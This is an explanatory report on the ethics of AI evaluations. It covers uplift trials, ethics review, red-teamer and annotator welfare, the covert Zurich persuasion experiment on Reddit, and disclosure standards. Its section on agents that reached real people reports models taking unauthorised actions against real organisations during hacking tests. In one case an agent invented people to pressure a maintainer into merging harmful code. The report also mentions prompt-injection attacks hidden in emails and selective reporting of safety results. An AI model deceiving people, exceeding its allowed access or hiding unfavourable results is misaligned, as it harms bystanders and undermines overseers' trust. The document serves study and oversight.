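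A trial whose answer is already known fails the requirement of value. If several trials have shown that similar models help novices with the same written tasks, and the developer will keep its biological safeguards whatever the result, another trial would only take up participants' time.

Underpowered trials are harder to judge. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials with only 10 and 8 people per condition, and several other company trials with no published sample size. A trial with 8 people per group would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. Anthropic measured accuracy or task scores, which can carry more information than success or failure, so its trials may have had more power than that, but trials this small would still miss many effects that matter.

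In *The Continuing Unethical Conduct of Underpowered Clinical Trials* (2002), Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin argue that underpowered trials are unethical, with few exceptions such as trials for rare diseases, and that researchers should tell participants when a trial is underpowered. Bacchetti and colleagues disagree in *Ethics and Sample Size* (2005). They point out that each participant bears the same burden in a small trial as in a large one, while each additional participant usually adds less information than the one before. A small trial may therefore produce more knowledge per person.

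Bacchetti and colleagues are right if someone later combines the results of several small trials. For that to be possible, developers must publish each trial's sample size and full results, which those in Vaccaro and colleagues' list often failed to do. The argument also assumes that each added participant contributes less than the one before, which may not be true when a trial informs a single decision. As in the worked example of a developer choosing safeguards, a test can have no value until it is accurate enough to change the choice. A trial with 8 people per group may be too small to reach that accuracy, in which case adding participants would make it more useful per person.

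It is fair to judge researchers by what they could have known beforehand. The Active Site trial ended up underpowered. But its power would have been about 76% even at the lower success rates that outside forecasters had predicted, so Active Site did not recruit people for a study it should have known was hopeless.

Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots to estimate how often unaided novices succeed, and the arithmetic supports this. If one person in a pilot of ten succeeds, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, which is almost useless for planning. If three people in a pilot of 50 succeed, the interval runs from about 1% to 17%, which would have cast doubt on Active Site's assumed rate of 18.8%.

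Small pilots are still defensible when they are meant to teach researchers how to run a larger trial. The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos showed that its procedure was too easy, at little risk to the volunteers. Researchers go wrong when they present a pilot's results as conclusive about the model, or tell volunteers that the study measures the danger of AI when it is too small to do so.

An uninformative uplift trial usually wrongs its participants less than an uninformative drug trial would, because people in uplift trials mostly lose time, and researchers often pay them for it. The public may suffer more than the participants if a company uses a weak null result to justify releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

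### Danger to everyone else

Unlike medical research, where the main risk usually falls on the patient who takes the drug, an uplift trial can pose its main risk to people outside the study. A participant who learns to plan an attack is unharmed but may become a danger to others.

Ethics boards have little authority over this danger. Under the Common Rule, a board's assessment of risks should not include the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The Justice Department's version of the rule contains the same instruction.

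The regulation requires that the risks to subjects be reasonable, and the possible victims of a future attack are not subjects. That remains true even if a board argues that a participant's new skill is a direct effect of the trial and not an application of its findings. The Belmont commission took a broader view and wrote that the risks and benefits of research may affect society at large.

The exclusion has a good purpose. Without it, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies the study might support. In an uplift trial, though, the exclusion means the board can count better knowledge of AI risk as a benefit but cannot count the harm someone might do with that knowledge.

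The danger depends on what participants learn. Universities teach cell culture to many students every year, so another 150 people who have practised it add little risk. A trial in which volunteers work out how to obtain and spread a pathogen is more worrying. Researchers can reduce the danger by using harmless substitutes, splitting the work into unconnected tasks, screening participants, and limiting access to the models. Active Site turned off the models' safety classifiers, but it let participants use the models only on its devices during study hours and logged their activity.

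These precautions make a trial less realistic, and a larger sample can also increase the danger. Active Site would have needed a larger trial to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and that trial would have taught the skills to many more people. The extra statistical power easily justifies this when the procedure is harmless, but if the skills were dangerous in themselves, a reviewer might reasonably prefer a smaller trial and a less certain answer.

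### Who could review the danger

Advarra, a commercial ethics board, approved the protocol for Active Site's trial and all later changes to it. None of the trial's three named funders was a federal agency, so federal rules probably did not require Active Site to seek this approval. The trial also had an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews laboratory hazards. Participants gave written consent, completed safety training, and worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf".

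Commercial boards have a conflict of interest because the people who want approval pay for the review. In 2009, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office submitted a fake trial of an invented surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. University boards have a different conflict, since they review their own colleagues' studies. But a researcher can't easily take a rejected study to another university's board, as a company can with commercial boards.

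Active Site consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security about the danger to the public. The board advised on the trial's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. Two of its ten named members represented funders, one from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and one from the charity Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial, but these two representatives sat on the board that authorised publication.

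The arrangement did not prevent publication, but the results were fairly reassuring for developers. We don't know what would have happened if the models had raised the success rate fivefold. Developers would have had a commercial reason to keep the results private, and the Frontier Model Forum's representative could have cited a real security concern for doing so. A future trial could keep the funders' expertise and avoid most of this conflict by letting their representatives advise on safety but not vote on publication.

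Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes review uplift trials before data collection begins. Researchers would register their plans in a restricted database to protect sensitive details, and independent reviewers would check the methods early enough to ask for a larger sample or a better endpoint. The institutes can also consult officials who know about real threats. But they often depend on developers' cooperation for access to models, and may run similar trials themselves, so they would need to keep the reviewers separate from the staff who do the testing.

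Stanford University has tried another approach, a panel that considers the wider harms that ethics boards leave out, which Bernstein and colleagues describe in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers had to complete the panel's review before receiving certain grants. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said that it had influenced the design of their project. This shows that researchers will accept such a review, though not that the changes prevented any harm. The Frontier Model Forum and charities that fund uplift trials could impose a similar condition, which would extend review to private research that the Common Rule does not cover.

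### Red-teamers and annotators

Many people who work on evaluations are not research subjects. They include red-teamers and the annotators who label a model's outputs or check the test questions. Under the Common Rule, a person is a subject only if the researcher obtains information about that person. A red-teamer who gets a model to explain how to make a bomb has provided information about the model, so the developer can treat the red-teamer as a worker.

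A red-teamer can become a research subject when the research question changes. A study of whether chemists break a model's safeguards more often than other people, or of how the work affects red-teamers' mood, collects information about the people doing the testing. A company might not notice that its red-teamers have become subjects, because their daily work looks the same.

Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, treated their annotators as collaborators. They recruited lawyers and other human rights experts to judge whether test scenarios were realistic and the questions were sound. They report that the work did not require board review because it counted as "PPI rather than human subjects research". PPI usually stands for patient and public involvement, in which members of the public help design or carry out research. The classification is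 reasonable, since the experts were mainly judging the scenarios.

Thais and colleagues gave their expert annotators an acknowledgement instead of pay. They said so when recruiting and again on the survey form, and they let annotators withdraw without penalty. So many dropped out that three scenarios received no ratings. We can't tell whether pay would have prevented this, but treating annotators better can sometimes also improve the data.

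Other annotators have to work with distressing material. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), by the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo, reports on people at the outsourcing firm Sama who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to help OpenAI build a filter for toxic text. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some said the work had left them mentally scarred. They described the counselling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said they could see therapists individually or in groups. Yan's participants received $10 for about 11 minutes with a harmless simulation, or roughly $55 an hour. Living costs in Kenya and the United States explain part of the difference, but the workers with the more distressing task still received far less money and had no ethics board to protect them.

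Evidence from content moderation suggests that the harm can be serious. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that disturbing posts had damaged their mental health. The settlement does not prove what caused each person's illness. The work also differs, since moderators see a lot of real violence in images and video, while many red-teamers work mostly with text.

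But red-teamers may face a strain that content moderators don't, because they have to invent harmful requests and sometimes play the part of an abuser. Pendse and colleagues discuss this in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) and suggest borrowing protections from other professions with similar strains, such as the routines actors use to leave a disturbing role behind at the end of the day.

Some red-teaming projects seem to go well for participants. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful responses from a model. The researchers warned them about the content, encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, and asked how the work made them feel. The workers generally reported enjoying it, but people who found it upsetting may have stopped before anyone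 asked them, and a short survey can't detect harm that appears months later.

A developer can give workers the main protections of research ethics whether or not they legally count as research subjects. It can describe the worst material before they accept the job, let them refuse a topic without losing pay, and offer counselling that continues after their contract ends. It should also avoid paying only for successful attacks, since that rewards people for continuing when they are distressed. If an outsourcing firm employs the workers, the developer can write these terms into its contract with the firm and ask the workers directly whether the firm follows them.

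## People affected by a test who never agreed to it

Participants in uplift trials and paid red-teamers know they are part of a test. Bystanders, the people a test affects without their agreement, usually don't know, so they can't refuse or leave. Some researchers hide the test on purpose to see how people behave when they are not on guard. Others affect bystanders by accident, when an AI agent does more than its testers expected.

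### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a mark called a delta.

The researchers describe their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the model saw only the post. For a personalised reply, it also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. For a community-aligned reply, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

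| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI accounts also posed as people, including a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some kind of personal identity. The researchers also falsely told the model they used to profile users that those users had given informed consent.

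Swissinfo reports that the university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 as a set of four studies, of which only this one used AI bots. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". A spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI, but the committee's advice was not legally binding. The CMV Mod Team (2025) said in *META*, its announcement to the forum, that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

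The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum's users on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and that people come to the forum to talk to other people. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed to a harm to the forum as a whole, which may no longer work if people stop trusting that they are arguing with humans.

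Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the question important enough to justify it. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. They had also read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. The invented stories of abuse passed this check, so the researchers evidently did not regard them as harmful.

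The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. The moderators had wanted this as a deterrent, and it probably is one, because researchers' careers depend on papers. But copies of the draft still circulate, so people still use its findings even though no journal has reviewed them. Outsiders can't check the main result because the released comments aren't labeled by type of reply.

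### What the secrecy added to the evidence

Studies with willing participants can answer much of the same question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

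In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues could also investigate why the AI was more persuasive. When they limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from the volume of information. Because they knew who had taken part, they could also ask participants again a median of ten months later. By then, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

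A secret field experiment can still add to the evidence from paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not sign up for such conversations may respond differently, and that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. The Zurich researchers wanted to study unpaid people who did not know anyone was watching.

Their experiment only partly filled this gap. Users of r/changemyview are also volunteers in a sense, since they have asked strangers to change their minds. A delta is a public acknowledgement made on the day, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts from their analysis because someone had since deleted them. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, about half the average rate in the draft. The human baseline might also be lower if it included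 deleted posts, so we can't tell how much the AI's advantage would shrink.

The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. A made-up rape survivor may persuade people through the argument or the story, and the experiment can't separate the two. That matters less for learning what a dishonest campaign could achieve, since a real one would also lie. But the profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point over generic replies, well within the margin of error.

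The draft's most distinctive claim is that no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI, which is hard to show in a study that people have agreed to join. But the moderators had to reassure users in their announcement that one of the forum's rules would not stop them from discussing fake accounts, so some users may have had suspicions they did not feel free to post. Reddit had already removed about 20 of the 34 accounts for breaking its terms, though it may not have recognised them as AI.

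The Zurich team could not have known the results of a 2026 study, and with less evidence available in 2024, a real forum was a reasonable place to look for more. But the team could have asked a forum for permission, forbidden invented identities, and left out the profiling. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of old discussions from the same forum. That method can't show whether the original author would have changed their mind, but it deceives nobody on the forum.

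### When rules allow research without consent

Research ethics does not always require consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that taking part in a study is a service to others, so researchers owe people information about the risks even when these are low. But some useful studies would be impossible if everyone knew about them beforehand. Section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule allows an ethics board to waive consent, or to let researchers leave out some of the usual information, if it finds that the study meets five conditions. The rule probably did not bind the Zurich researchers, but its conditions are useful for examining what they did.

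The study must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. Most of the comments probably met this condition, because people on Reddit often argue with strangers, some of whom lie. But a false account of sexual abuse, sent to someone who has written about being abused, could do real harm, and the researcher who approved it could not know how vulnerable the reader was. A board could have limited the study to harmless topics, such as teachers' pay.

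The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. The researchers had a fair point that labeling each comment would have changed how people reacted, but that justifies hiding only which comments came from an AI, not the whole experiment. They could have asked the moderators to announce that for a few months some accounts would be artificial, and to let users opt out. The moderators say they would have refused, but a likely refusal does not make asking impracticable. They also told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first.

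Researchers who use identifiable private information must also show that they couldn't practicably do the work without using it in identifiable form. Reddit posts are public and most users post under pseudonyms, so a board might decide that this condition did not apply. If it did, the researchers could argue that nobody can study personalisation without personal details, but they could have asked volunteers for those details.

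The Zurich experiment does worst on the requirement that the waiver not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Users had posted on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI, and some had revealed painful things. A waiver would have overridden a protection they had reason to rely on.

Finally, researchers must give people more information afterwards whenever appropriate. The Zurich team did plan to disclose the experiment, and it gave the moderators a list of its accounts. But a public notice reaches only people who still read the forum. The team knew whose posts it had answered and could have written to each person to explain which statements were untrue. Such explanations matter because people are bad at spotting falsehoods. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether participants felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were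 inaccurate.

Other persuasion studies show that researchers can withhold information and still treat people properly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants consented, and learned at the end whether a human or an AI had tried to persuade them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants beforehand that some of the information might be inaccurate. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory went through a correction before leaving.

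### Agents that reached real people

In July 2026, an AISI test unintentionally affected bystanders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had connected the agents to the live internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

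Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

By these counts, Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The runs also can't show how often such behaviour happens elsewhere. In some of them, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct.

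AISI saw its clearest case yet of a model deceiving real people without being told to. But it could not establish whether the agents knew the people were real, so even this contact did not show how the agents behave when they believe the stakes are real.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer still had to deal with a fake campaign, and a member of the public took the trouble to examine the suspicious code in a safe environment. Their caution made up for AISI's lack of live monitoring. AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding.

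AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had dealt with. The report was public by 5 August, when the software developer Simon Willison linked to it (Willison, 2026). This disclosure was far quicker than the Zurich one, though AISI was dealing with an accident and had no experiment to protect.

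Since then, AISI has been tightening limits on internet access and building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. They are also checking that the challenges can be solved as intended and searching old tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* compares the incident with earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents got onto the open internet during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's tests dated back to April, although the company disclosed the breaches only on 30 July. Testers can't warn the people their agents affect if they don't know what the agents are doing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company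 that hosts AI models, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Whether a bystander is a human subject

The Reddit users were research subjects because the researchers intervened in their discussions and collected information about them by recording whether they changed their minds.

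The open-source maintainer is a harder case. A board would probably conclude that the maintainer was not a subject when the test began, because AISI was studying the model and had no plan to contact anyone. The maintainer's reply was an unwanted by-product. Still, one could argue that AISI obtained information about the maintainer by interacting with them through its agent, as a researcher does through a questionnaire.

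That could change if the researchers then studied how people responded. An evaluator who deliberately sent agents to maintainers and counted how many approved the code would be doing research on the maintainers, even if the paper's title mentioned only the model. Describing the approval rate as a measure of the model's skill would not exempt the study from review, because the rate also measures what the maintainers did.

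Research ethics gives less protection to someone who is involved in a test by accident than to someone who agrees to take a ten-minute survey. Other rules cover part of the gap. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service, and breaking into computers without permission is a crime in many countries. But these rules mostly apply after the damage is done. Before any test that connects an agent to the outside world, evaluators should therefore ask whom the agent could reach, how staff would notice, and who would tell those people, even if nobody counts as a research subject.

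### Safer designs and what they give up

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by giving up some realism. How much the lost realism matters depends on the decision they want to inform.

The safest option for testing agents is a simulated internet, with copies of websites and invented people. AISI's main reason for allowing internet access was to let agents download tools, and in a simulation they can download approved tools from a local copy. But the simulation lacks the unpredictability of real people and services, and the model is more likely to notice that it is being tested. Having volunteers play the maintainers would restore some of that unpredictability, but each run would cost much more.

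Researchers can also test on a real system whose owner agrees. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents and ten professionals could find security flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The university set limits in advance, and no agent went outside them. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while university staff monitored the network. The best agent found nine real flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals.

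This design keeps the messiness of a real network, but because staff are watching for a test, it can't show how quickly they would notice an unexpected attack. It also doesn't remove bystanders altogether, since a university can consent to a test of its network, but the students and employees who use the network have not each agreed. Lin and colleagues banned disruptive actions because they recognised that testers could unintentionally affect these users.

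Researchers can study deceptive messages by showing them in a survey, without ever sending them. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) tested AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link. The researchers recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who knew that the emails were fake. Each participant described their job and named a colleague, and a model used these details to write emails at four levels of personalisation. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose what they would do with it.

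With each level, the emails became 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that someone would choose to open the link rose by 28%. The odds roughly doubled over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest. Participants said an email was believable when its details fitted their daily work, and that wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

People who know that an email is fake may judge it very differently from people clearing a full inbox, so an employer can't use these figures to estimate how many staff would click. Francia and colleagues make this clear, and contrast their survey with a field experiment in which Czybik and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails to about 7,700 people and counted clicks. An employer can still use the survey to learn which details to warn staff about. To estimate the click rate, the employer could ask staff to agree to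 receive a fake email at some point in the next six months. They would be a little more alert than usual, but the test would take place in their real inboxes.

### Whether AI systems could be owed protection

Some researchers ask whether the model under test might be owed something. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) study how one could measure a model's welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for it, if it had any. They do not claim that current models do. In one experiment, they asked Claude models what they liked to talk about, then let the models explore a virtual building where one room held messages on those topics and others held coding problems, repetitive tasks or insults. The models' stated preferences often matched where they went, though more closely for some models than for others.

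In a second experiment, researchers gave the models a questionnaire about wellbeing, and the answers generally changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. This is a serious problem for consent, because if a model agrees to a test under one wording and refuses under another, nobody knows which answer to respect. A developer can also train a model to agree. And it isn't clear who would be consenting, since one set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once, with no memory shared between them.

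A research subject's right to withdraw is easier to imitate for a model than consent is. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, partly out of concern for their possible welfare. But a tester can immediately open a new conversation with the same model, which will not remember having left. A general right to leave would also let a model avoid tests of whether it is dangerous. If models turn out to deserve protection, rules for animal research may be a better guide than consent forms. Animals can't consent either, so reviewers ask whether the experiment is necessary, whether fewer animals would do, and whether the researchers could make it less unpleasant.

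## Deciding what to disclose

After a test, the evaluator has to decide how much of it to publish. Leaving out a detail can mislead readers, but some details would help an attacker or spoil the test for later use. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the international network of AI institutes, recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with deliberate exceptions.

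### What a reader needs

Each item below prevents a particular mistake.

| What the report should state | Mistake a reader can make without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Applying a result about ordinary users to determined attackers |
| Model version and settings | Crediting the released model with an earlier version's result |
| Safeguards on or off | Taking a refusal for inability, or a hidden ability for something the public can use |
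| Elicitation effort | Taking a half-hearted attempt for a weak model |
| Number of cases and uncertainty | Taking a chance difference for a real one |
| Comparison group | Thinking a score is low when human experts score lower |
| Conflicts of interest | Giving the evaluator's judgement too much weight |
| Tests run but not reported | Taking the best of several results for the only one |

The model version matters because outside evaluators often start work before a model is finished. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during development) of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Further training may enable the released model to do a dangerous task that a checkpoint failed.

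The Canadian guidance illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The score could easily differ on a similar set of questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 is therefore not clearly better. Even if it answered four more questions correctly and matched the first model on all the others, two equally good models that differed on four questions would have a one in eight chance of all four favoring the same model. Readers can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes results for each question, or at least the number of questions on which the models differed.

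### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should measure a model's dangerous abilities before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. The first result shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the second shows how well they work. The team illustrated this with four models that are now old. It asked them questions about hazardous chemistry to measure their knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests a weapon-maker might send and counted how often the models complied.

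| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader could not tell GPT-4o from o1 by accuracy alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 have similar compliance, but o1 would be a far more knowledgeable assistant to an attacker who got past its safeguards.

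Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. They call the exercise a proof of concept. They also looked at what developers had published. OpenAI had reported both abilities and results with safeguards for o1. Anthropic had reported only abilities for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

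Readers can make the opposite mistake and assume that a test without safeguards shows how the product behaves, as OpenAI (2026) warned in August. A report should also date its safeguard results, because a developer can change a classifier after release without changing the model.

### Leaving out the bad results

Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of producing a safe-looking result on a test. If the developer runs five independent tests, the chance that all five raise the alarm is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance of at least one safe-looking result is therefore:

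1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

A developer that publishes only its favourable results will have something reassuring to publish about two dangerous models out of three.

What a published pass means depends on what happened to the other tests. As in the earlier worked example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous before testing, and each test clears 80% of safe models. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

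| What the developer did | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Ran one test, which the model passed | 6% |
| Ran five, and published one pass without mentioning the rest | 14% |
| Ran five, and published one pass and four alarms | 94% |

In that example, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. A regulator who believes the developer ran only one test would accept a release without safeguards. The regulator would not accept it if they knew that the developer ran five tests and would have hidden any alarms.

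Tests of the same model are rarely independent, because a weakness in elicitation may affect all of them. If all five always agreed, the chance of a safe-looking result would stay at 20%. Selection can occur even when the developer is honest, because staff who look for bugs after an alarming result, but not after a reassuring one, will end up with too many reassuring results.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies have been selective in tests of general ability, trying several variants of a model on the same benchmark and comparing their own models with competitors' outdated scores. Companies could do the same with safety tests.

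Critics can be selective too, by trying many attacks and reporting the one that worked best. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided this bias when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It used 31 publicly known attacks that try to hijack an AI agent with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. CAISI chose the best attack for each situation on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on a different set. The best of 31 attacks usually scores well partly by luck, and testing it on new scenarios removes that advantage.

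### Registering the test in advance

Registration lets readers see what a report has left out. Before testing, the evaluator files a dated plan listing the model version, the tests, the main outcome and the method of analysis. Anyone can later compare the plan with the report and ask about a missing test or a changed outcome. Readers of the Active Site trial could judge its late change to a success threshold because the original threshold was on record.

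Medicine offers some evidence that registration changes what gets reported. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US agency. Registration became standard for such trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials from before then, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 from afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

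Registration is harder for AI developers because they test a model many times while building it, and registering every run would be impractical. A developer could instead register the final tests it will use to justify the release decision. It might still run those tests privately first and register only the ones it expects the model to pass, so registration works better if an outside body chooses some of the tests or repeats them on the final model.

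If a plan contains dangerous details, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that is computed from the document and changes if anyone alters a word. The evaluator can later show the plan to a regulator, who can check that it matches the code.

### STREAM and the 2025 model reports

Several groups have turned these needs into reporting standards. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as separate questions about human and automated graders. They fall under six headings:

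- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the evaluator built and scored the test
- how the evaluator elicited the model's abilities
- how the model performed, and how uncertain the result is
- how people or some other baseline performed
- how the developer interpreted the results

STREAM's last heading includes questions that system cards seldom address: how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed notably, and what finding would prove their conclusion wrong. STREAM also calls for one sample question and answer. Its criteria cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

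In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared STREAM with the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two people separately graded most tests, and the companies could comment on the grades.

Of the 23 criteria in the main comparison, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and 7 were met by none. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-described test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-described test in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the one in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. None of the reports included a sample question, gave full details of elicitation,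 or specified a result that would overturn the developer's conclusion.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, which showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

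The o3 report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended asking for every correct answer, and on that harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published, and it did disclose the format. But most readers would not have guessed that the easier format might hide an improvement.

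The comparison is limited because the developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed and the graders had helped write the standard. It also covers only three reports, all from early 2025, so it can't show how well current system cards would do.

### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

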